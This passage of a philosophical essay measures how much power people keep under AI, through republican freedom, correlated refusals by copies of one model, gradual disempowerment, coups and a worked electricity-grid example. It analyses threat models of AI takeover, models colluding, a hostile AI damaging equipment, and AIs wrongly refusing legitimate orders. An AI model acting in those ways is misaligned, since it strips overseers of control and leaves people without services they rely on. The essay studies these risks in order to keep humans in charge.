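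Sparrow also considers an AI built so that it could never want to harm people. He accepts that human freedom would survive if an AI *could not* act against our interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also questions whether a machine limited in this way would be an agent, and points out that if its motives were fixed, any error in its idea of our interests would be permanent.

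The weakest part of Sparrow's case is his claim that people would remain subject to such a machine's whims because it could harm them if it wanted to. A machine that can't form the wish has no such whims. Pettit's theory allows for this inability. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check on someone's power if it disables them in the way a phobia does, but not if it is only a moral conviction. Engineers would therefore have to build an aversion that works like a phobia and show that it would last. If they could, we could leave the harmful behaviour out of the stated set when calculating guaranteed power, but METR's doubts about ruling out misalignment suggest that nobody can show this yet.

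### Luck's parallel with God

Luck does not deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but asks whether that would be so bad. Luck first considers God in place of the AI. If we should want nothing to dominate us, and God could interfere arbitrarily in our choices, then we should not want God to exist. This conclusion is unwelcome to "pro-theists", Luck's term for people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe there is one.

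Luck borrows a conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argues that a being who knows everything and is perfectly free from irrational influences would always do what is best. But Luck's argument only requires a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and who is able to intervene, even if God never does.

To accept Sparrow's argument about AI but not the one about God, a pro-theist needs a relevant difference between the two. Luck looks for one in each of Sparrow's reasons:

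- **Goodness.** God would interfere only from good motives, but people would have no more control over God's interference than over the AI's.
- **Consultation.** God might consider people's preferences before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed.
- **Limits on desire.** God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, and most people still regard God as an agent. By the same standard, an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too.
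- **Equality.** Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal.

Since none of these separates God from the AI, a pro-theist has to reject one of the premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first, that we should want to be free, or at least that we should want to be completely free.

The main argument for this compares two possible futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people develop technologies that gradually corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If the AI can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If the AI can do so when that is appropriate, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. On this view, we should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while something can still interfere with us for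 the right reasons.

Luck finds support for this in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't help dominating their children to some extent, because removing all arbitrary power from parents would deprive children of good care and intimacy. She wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children. Even then, interference has to be worth the loss of freedom. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette would meet that test, but stepping in whenever a parent scolds a child too harshly would be wrong.

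The two futures are a good argument for letting an AI prevent atrocities. Republicans already accept that laws can stop one group from attacking another, as long as people control the laws, so they might try to treat the AI the same way. People could instruct it in advance to stop any such attack, much as the man gave his friend the key to the cabinet. But the man gets his key back after 24 hours, and the instruction would be useless if a corrupted humanity could cancel it. The AI would therefore need some power that people could not take back. Luck may be right that this is worth having, but the example doesn't justify letting the AI control which rooms a harmless woman can enter.

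It also assumes that the AI interferes for the right reasons, which someone would have to check in practice. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. In a published reply, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) consider the approach highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works and even more problematic if we don't. That ordering makes sense, because people who don't understand an AI can't tell whether it is likely to use its power well.

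Luck's argument does not change the woman's guaranteed power, which is still 1 bit. That may be an acceptable amount for her to have if the AI is good enough.

### Whether only the probability of interference matters

Other philosophers reject the republican definition of freedom itself. Moen describes the *pure negative* view of Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you. On this view, someone's uncontrolled power over you does not by itself make you unfree. Garnett explains in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (2022) that these philosophers treat freedom as a matter of degree, which depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents a person from making.

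Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were objecting to what republicans mean by freedom, not to their political recommendations. The two can also explain why slaves are usually unfree even when nobody is stopping them from doing anything. On their account, a master's power makes future interference more likely, and the more likely it is, the less freedom the slave has. They add that having to flatter a master also reduces a slave's freedom, since a slave who must bow to his master before going to market is not free to go without bowing.

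Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer holds that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free, because there is practically no chance he will interfere with them.

On this view, a woman whose wishes are certain to be granted is as free as someone with a master key, and her conditional power of 3 bits is the right figure. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is hostile, we should use the average of 2.78 bits instead. Conditional power can also reflect the burden of asking, if we describe her goals in enough detail. For example, she can't attain the goal "be in room 5 without having asked anyone" even with the most helpful AI.

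Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether anyone will interfere with the slave is a question of likelihood, to be settled by the facts of the case. Pettit does not think this explains why the slave is unfree, since a slave with a sufficiently reliable master would then be free. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that the real objection to such a master is instead that the slave has an inferior status, and Simpson finds this persuasive. It is less clear how this objection applies to a machine. The woman might not feel inferior to a robot that opens doors, but she might well be subordinate to the company that decides which doors it opens.

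Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. On their account, republicans accept that no protection is perfect, but want protection to be as likely as possible to work if a powerful agent decides to interfere, however unlikely that decision is. Guaranteed power similarly depends on how likely it is to hold if an AI system decides to stop cooperating, however unlikely that decision is.

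Suppose the AI in the woman's building is certain to try to bar rooms 3 and 4 tonight, but a mechanical clamp stops the bars 95% of the time. The building next door has no clamp, but its AI has only a 5% chance of wanting to bar the same two rooms. Leaving aside rooms 5 to 8, suppose that in each building both bars fall or neither does. Each person then has a 95% chance of getting into room 3 or room 4, whichever they choose, which gives each of them about 1.93 bits on average. On the pure negative view they are equally free. But the woman's guaranteed power is also 1.93 bits, while her neighbour's is only 1 bit, because nothing would protect him if his AI wanted to keep him out.

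This comparison depends heavily on the 5% figure. Kramer's giant seems harmless because the story stipulates his character, but nobody can stipulate an AI's. If we could estimate how an AI will behave as reliably as we can estimate the clamp's failure rate, it would be reasonable to call the two people equally free. An AI's good record doesn't give us an estimate that reliable, though we wouldn't need one if the power were guaranteed.

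Guaranteed power doesn't match Pettit's view exactly. If the woman tells the AI to keep room 3 barred for 24 hours, and the AI can't go back on this, she loses a room tonight even though nobody dominates her. In this respect the measure is closer to what Christian List and Laura Valentini call "freedom as independence", on which controlled interference also makes people less free. Carter and Shnayderman argue in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that this position, midway between the liberal and republican ones, is untenable. They trace the position to the idea that the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, whereas liberals weigh constraints by how probable they are.

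### Whether anyone could escape domination

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. Suppose a slave has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him on his own, but any two together are. If one master wants to attack him and the other two are too kind to join in, the slave is clearly dominated, because he depends on both of them staying kind. If the first master becomes kind as well, an attack is less likely, but the slave still does what he wants only because his masters choose not to combine against him.

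Simpson's real-world example is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not two. Suppose the villagers all come to reject the caste system, and he no longer thinks about being attacked. Only their convictions have changed, and under Pettit's theory convictions don't count as protection, so he is still dominated, as is everyone else who lives among other people, including kings and generals.

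Pettit relies on citizens' power to resist their government, which they have as a group even when nobody is using it, so he can't easily reply that a group has no power until its members act together. Simpson argues that citizens who could combine against the state could also combine against any one person. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with depending on other people's restraint, and therefore requires *civic virtue*, a willingness not to use power wrongly.

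The same objection applies to guaranteed power, which depends on predicting what everyone except the AI will do. If we treated everyone as a possible opponent, we would have to allow for the owner, the porter and a few builders walling up the hallway. Then neither the woman nor the man next door with his master key could guarantee anything. So someone could fairly ask why we should treat the AI with more suspicion than the neighbours.

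Lovett and Pettit answer that a collection of people who *might* form a team does not yet have the power of one. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of them would succeed if they attacked her together, but first they would both have to want to, know that the other wanted to, and have a plan they could both recognise, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even asking a neighbour about this is risky. Most pairs of neighbours therefore can't attack her as things stand, so they don't dominate her.

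Lovett and Pettit call a group that already meets these conditions a capable team, and it can dominate someone without doing anything. Their example is a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the others will help enforce it. Citizens can be a capable team against an abusive government because they expect others to support a protest and have organisations that can arrange one. The same habits make it harder to gang up on a random individual, since anyone who proposed it would probably meet opposition.

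This answer works well for strangers in a park but less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily become a team. They say he is responding to the *probability* that the masters will gain the power to interfere, not to a power they already have. This is a large concession, because it makes the slave's reason for fear depend on how likely the masters are to gain that power, even when they could easily do so.

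Their answer does explain why we can treat the AI differently from the neighbours. An AI that controls six doors can take the rooms from the woman without a partner. If three weaker robots had to work together to shut her in, we would need to know whether they could discover one another's intentions and agree on a plan. Copies of one model on a shared network might find that much easier than strangers in a park would. Cutting off their private communication could then protect her as much as weakening their arms.

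Simpson also remarks that machines might one day protect people without intending to, which people cannot do. An ordinary lock already does this in a small way, since it keeps intruders out whatever anyone wants. An AI with a policy of its own would be more like another neighbour, because its protection would depend on that policy.

If Simpson is right despite these replies, an AI's good character can contribute to people's freedom just as a neighbour's can. Conditional power, or an average that allows for a chance of hostility, is then a better measure than guaranteed power. But he counts internal restraint only if it is sufficient, and people have had much longer to learn when they can trust their neighbours.

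### Power, luck and ability

In a 1980 critique of measures of voting power, the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He separated two reasons why someone might get what she wants. Her *luck* is her chance of getting it without trying, and her *decisiveness* is how much trying adds to that chance. A voter who always agrees with the majority gets her way even if she stays at home, so she is successful without being decisive.

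The distinction separates some of the ways a person's wishes might always be granted. Suppose the woman wants to be in room 5.

| How she gets there | Chance without trying | Chance if she tries | Decisiveness | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes everyone to room 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| The AI reads her wish in her face and takes her to that room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 bits |
| The AI opens whichever door she asks for | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |
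| She has a master key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |

In the top row she is lucky that the AI's choice suits her. Conditional power reflects this because it also depends on what would happen if she wanted a different room. Barry's measure gives the same result for the AI that reads her wishes, although that AI would take her elsewhere if she changed her mind. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, calls people *systematically lucky* if their position in society regularly brings them what they want without effort. Someone looked after by an AI that anticipates her wishes would fit that description.

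Neither measure distinguishes asking the AI from using a key. When the woman asks for room 5, her request decides where she goes, so she has some power. But unless she can also switch the AI off, replace it or hold it to a binding commitment, she does not control whether it keeps answering requests and is only lucky that it does. Guaranteed power measures how much power she would still have if it stopped.

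Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), makes a different distinction, between *ability* and what he calls *ableness*. A pianist without a piano still has the ability to play but lacks ableness, which depends on her actual circumstances. If the AI stops opening room 5, the woman loses ableness. She can still walk through a doorway, and a locksmith could restore her access in an afternoon. If she has forgotten the way to rooms 1 and 2, she has lost an ability, which a locksmith cannot restore. The Turkish pupils who practised maths with plain GPT-4 would have regained the ableness to solve their exam problems if they had been given the chatbot again, but they would have had to learn the maths to solve them without it.

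## Judging whether humanity as a whole keeps power

A prime minister can collect taxes only if officials assess them, banks transfer the money, and most people pay without being forced. If they all refused, she would have only the power of one person acting alone. A strict version of guaranteed power treats everyone else as a possible opponent, and by that standard no head of government in history has had much power. Why, then, should humanity have to meet this standard with AI when nobody meets it with other people?

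Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, that a tyrant rules countless people through the eyes and hands they lend him, and would fall if they stopped serving him. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler needs workers, specialists, money and people willing to carry out punishments, and subjects can withhold all of these. When rebel officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within a week.

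Legitimate governments depend on cooperation just as much as the rebels in Berlin did, and we still say they have power, so dependence alone can't be what is wrong with relying on AI. A better reason to treat AI differently is that its cooperation could fail in a different way, and an AI might lose much less by refusing than people do.

### Separate refusals and shared ones

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 clerks and has to close if more than 50 of them refuse to work on the same day. Each clerk has a 1% chance of refusing on any given day, independently of the others. About ten refuse on an average day, and the chance that more than 50 do is less than one in a billion billion, so the government can rely on the office without relying on any particular clerk.

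Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one AI model replace the clerks. Each copy also has a 1% chance of refusing on a given day, but whatever makes one copy refuse makes all of them refuse. The average is still ten refusals a day, but the office now closes about one day in a hundred, and the chance that it closes at least once in a year is 97%. An inspector who tested clerks and copies one at a time would find the same 1% refusal rate for both and would not detect that the copies refuse together.

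Using several models helps only if the office has spare capacity. If five unrelated models each do a fifth of the work, the office loses the work of 200 clerks whenever one model refuses. It can't spare that much, so it closes on about 5% of days, more often than with a single model. If it could, it would close only when at least two models refused on the same day, or about one day in a thousand. Models from different companies may also share faults if the companies trained them in similar ways.

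The 1% risk that affects every copy at once is an extreme case. Copies receive different instructions and see different things, so they won't always act alike. People can also refuse together, as they did in Berlin. But strikers usually have to find a common grievance and organise, which gives a government time to notice and negotiate. Copies of a model might all refuse without communicating, because they respond to the same situation in the same way.

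Workers who refuse to run a service also tend to need it themselves. A power worker on strike loses pay and may have no electricity at home. People have some influence over an AI for now because it needs electricity, chips and technicians, and the company that runs it needs customers. If machines took over the power stations and chip factories too, an AI could refuse to work for people without losing anything it needed.

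### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose this kind of influence even if no AI ever refused an order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without humans. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

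If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, governments and companies have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. They also argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would stop them. If the state then supports the people who lost their jobs, they come to depend on it as it stops needing their taxes.

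People's conditional power could rise while this happens. Suppose a mining company employs everyone in a town, and each household's wages let it choose among eight ways of living. The company then automates the mine and, out of generosity, pays each household enough to choose among 16, so a household's conditional power rises from 3 bits to 4. If the company had stopped paying before automation, the miners could have closed the mine until it restored their wages, so each household could secure its 3 bits. After automation, they have no labor to withhold. If the payments stop, a household whose savings leave it two ways of living can secure only 1 bit.

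The AI in the mine has done only what the company wanted. If we calculated guaranteed power by considering only cases where the AI disobeys its owner, we would miss the town's loss. The set of possible AI behaviours also has to include whatever the AI might do on the orders of the people who control it.

A critical forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they earn wages, governments can tax that income. The post therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a few people's hands. Its author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post also asks how the leaders of the most powerful countries and companies could lose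 control against their will if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. Whether humanity keeps power also depends on how we add up individuals' power. Ten people with eight attainable goals each have 3 bits apiece, or 30 bits in total. One owner with about a billion attainable goals and nine people with one each also have 30 bits. Heitzig and Potham's robot instead tries to keep the sum of 1/(number of attainable goals) across people low. That sum is 1.25 for the ten equals and about 9 for the owner and the other nine.

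Owning capital is also a form of power that depends on cooperation, because a share in a company is worth something only if managers, courts and police respect it. If AI systems did those jobs, owners would depend on those systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that people who expect the state, the economy or culture to correct one of the others tend to overlook that all three are coming to rely less on humans at the same time. He accepts that states can regulate economies, that culture can influence states and that economic power can shape culture.

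Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down. People have often fought back against new technology, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Within societies, Jedlička thinks conflict could break out between people whose jobs depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

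Resistance seems likely, but Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. The writers could bargain because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it became effective. If they are right, people have the most influence over how society adopts AI while their work is still needed, so waiting for the harm to become obvious would be risky. The forum post argues instead that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI.

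### Different ways of losing power

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes a more hostile scenario, in which AI systems seek and gain a great deal of power without caring about human wellbeing. He asks what people would lose. AI systems could gain power without taking any from people. For example, someone who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients gain power too, because they can do more when healthy. Bales therefore thinks an argument for human disempowerment has to explain how the AI's gain would become people's loss, and he distinguishes three forms the loss could take.

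| Form | What happens to people | What AI systems would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | Enough power to control people, and something to gain or fear from them |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good lives for themselves | Control of most of the resources people need, and goals that always require more |
| Disenfranchisement | They have little influence over how civilisation develops | Control of most of civilisation, and very large, long-term goals |

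Bales treats the mere ability to control people as a form of domination, but focuses on AI systems that use that ability. Their two main reasons would be to make people work for them and to stop people from interfering. These reasons apply only if the AI systems are powerful enough to control people but not so powerful that human labour is useless to them and human opposition is harmless. Bales calls this range of abilities the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even within it, an AI might do better by trading with people than by using force, since people could retaliate with AI systems of their own.

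An AI could incapacitate humanity without controlling anyone, by taking the land and energy people need to live. Bales thinks this is most likely if AI systems have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, since an AI with modest goals would have no use for that much. He also notes that many AI systems with modest goals might together use up the same resources.

People could be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those humans might be able to achieve many more goals than people can today, so their power, measured in bits, could be higher than ever, even though they would have no say in most of what happened.

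He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI and that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. That is fair for deliberate takeover, but he sets aside other routes to disempowerment, including the world becoming too complex for people to understand and shape. It also takes much less for an AI to be *able* to control people than to have a reason to. Guaranteed power can therefore fall a long way before any of the three rows in the table describes people's situation.

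### Depending on what AI systems want

In his 2024 notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "vulnerability-to-alignment condition" for a situation in which AI systems could try to take over with some chance of success, so that human control depends on their choosing not to try. One AI might be able to take over alone, or several might have to act together. Many systems could also leave people with very little power without coordinating, if each took some for itself.

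We could respond by preventing AI systems from getting into that position, making sure they don't want to take over, or making sure they would fail if they tried. Carlsmith thinks people should look hard for ways to get the benefits of superintelligent AI without becoming vulnerable at all. He is less hopeful about avoiding vulnerability to a *group* of AI systems. If only another superintelligent AI can stop a superintelligent AI from taking over, anyone who builds one has to rely on the motives of at least some such systems. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not clearly true. Using several models to check one another would then protect people only if the models didn't all turn against them. The tax office has the same problem with copies of one model.

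People can also create the vulnerability themselves by voluntarily handing power to AI. Carlsmith returned to the question in a 2025 essay with the same title. He does not count such transfers as a loss of control, but he points out that they make later misbehaviour by AI more effective. An AI can sabotage a company's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work, and AI systems can coerce people more easily if they already run the police and the army. The possible cases range from an AI that escapes from a locked-down laboratory and has to seize almost everything, to one where people have handed over their companies, courts and armies before anything goes wrong.

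Each of these transfers would reduce guaranteed power and probably increase conditional power. Someone who waited for an AI to break a rule before worrying would miss the whole change, because until then the AI would only have accepted what people gave it.

### An AI that refuses a usurper

An AI's ability to refuse may threaten human power, but it could also protect people from other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Today, anyone who wants to take power needs soldiers and officials who will obey, as the failed coup in Berlin shows. A leader with AI soldiers and administrators loyal only to him would not need those people. Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with coups and checking them for secret loyalties.

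In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic points out that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed many people's help. It wants Claude to act as a similar check by refusing to help with them, even if Anthropic itself gives the order.

An AI that can refuse a usurper can also refuse a legitimate government. It has to decide which is which, perhaps during a disputed election or a state of emergency when courts and ministers disagree. Suppose it receives 10,000 suspicious-looking orders and only one is part of a coup. If it judges 99% of orders correctly, it will probably refuse that one, but it will also refuse about 100 legitimate orders. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistake, so if a government relied on one model, the AI systems in its army, tax office and courts could all refuse orders at once.

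These mistakes would do much less harm if people could still do the work themselves. A legitimate government whose AI wrongly refused an order could ask soldiers and officials to carry it out, though they would take longer. A usurper could ask them too, but they might refuse, as the civil servants did in Berlin. The AI's refusal would then leave the decision to people, whereas an AI that took control to prevent a coup might itself be carrying out a coup. Refusal only leaves the decision to people if enough of them still know how to do the job and the AI doesn't try to stop them.

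People planning an AI-enabled coup would also have to consider whether they could trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters have to rely on the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. A new dictator might then have great conditional power but almost no guaranteed power.

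### An illustration: running an electricity grid

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI balances electricity supply and demand across a region, and doing this by hand would take 200 trained operators. The company has kept only 40, who can supply a fifth of the region's electricity. Each operator can train one new person a year while still working, so the number of operators doubles every year until it reaches 200.

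The AI might *refuse* part of the work, such as a government order to cut off one district during a shortage so that another has enough power. If it lets the operators work the switches themselves, 40 people may be enough to carry out the order, and the rest of the grid keeps running. If it refuses all of the work, the operators can supply only a fifth of the region unless they persuade it to start again.

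With *removal*, the company has 40 operators at first, 80 after a year and 160 after two years. It reaches 200 after about 2.3 years.

If the AI turns *hostile*, it could damage equipment before anyone stops it. Suppose it destroys the transformers that serve half of the region, and replacements take three years to arrive. Even if the operators disconnect the AI the same day and have enough staff, they can't supply more than half of the region until the replacements are in place.

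| What the AI does | Supply on the first day | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a fifth of the work and lets people do it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops working for good | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Damages half of the grid before people disconnect it | 20% | 40% | 50% | 100% |

If the operators couldn't disconnect the AI, they couldn't guarantee any supply. Equipment the AI can't control, such as a mechanical switch that cuts the power before a transformer overheats, could prevent the damage. More trained staff would help in all the other cases but wouldn't make the transformers arrive sooner.

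Recovery also takes longer when fewer operators remain. If the company had kept 20, it would need about 3.3 years to get back to 200, because each halving of the staff adds a year. If it had kept none, nobody could train the first new operator. The shortage could begin before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, so young people might stop training as operators several years too early.

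A fifth of the normal supply might be enough for hospitals and water pumps, if the operators can direct it there. The company could test this by running those services by hand for a weekend. But the test might give too optimistic a result if the same AI model also ran the region's telephones and trains. If every copy stopped at once, the operators might not be able to reach the substations or call one another. Regulators would therefore have to test several services together, especially those that use the same model.

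### What robust control costs

Suppose the company employs 100 operators instead of 40, at $150,000 each, so that people can still run the grid without the AI. This adds $9 million a year. If the AI were lost, the operators could supply half of the region on the first day and all of it after a year. If this would reduce the damage from losing the AI by $3 billion, the extra staff are worth paying for as long as the chance of losing it is above 0.3% a year. Nobody knows that chance well, but a backup for an essential service can be worth paying for even when the risk isn't very high.

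If people had to be able to do *everything* without AI, they would have to give up much more. They would lose any service too complex for them to run themselves, including some that could save many lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. This would be a strong argument for accepting power that is less guaranteed if we could be sure the AI was well aligned, but METR's review suggests we can't be sure yet.

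Carlsmith treats the choice as a trade-off between safety, meaning that AI systems don't escape human control and end up in charge, and access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He calls safety without those benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary. But he points out that one of the benefits could be help with safety itself, such as designing safer AI systems or improving cooperation between governments. People who gave up too much help from AI might be less safe later.

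Some benefits don't require people to keep depending on AI. If an AI discovers a drug and people learn how to make it, they can keep treating patients without the AI. If the AI instead adjusts each patient's treatment every hour in ways no doctor understands, the patients need it to keep cooperating. Both might save the same number of lives this year, but only the drug adds to people's stand-alone power. Developers could therefore avoid some of the drawbacks of robust control by using AI more for discoveries that people can learn to use than for services that only AI can run.

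Competition makes this harder. A grid company that pays for 60 extra operators has higher costs than one that doesn't, and customers won't notice a difference while the AI works. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand over more control. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every grid company to show each year that its staff can keep the hospitals and water pumps running with the AI disconnected.
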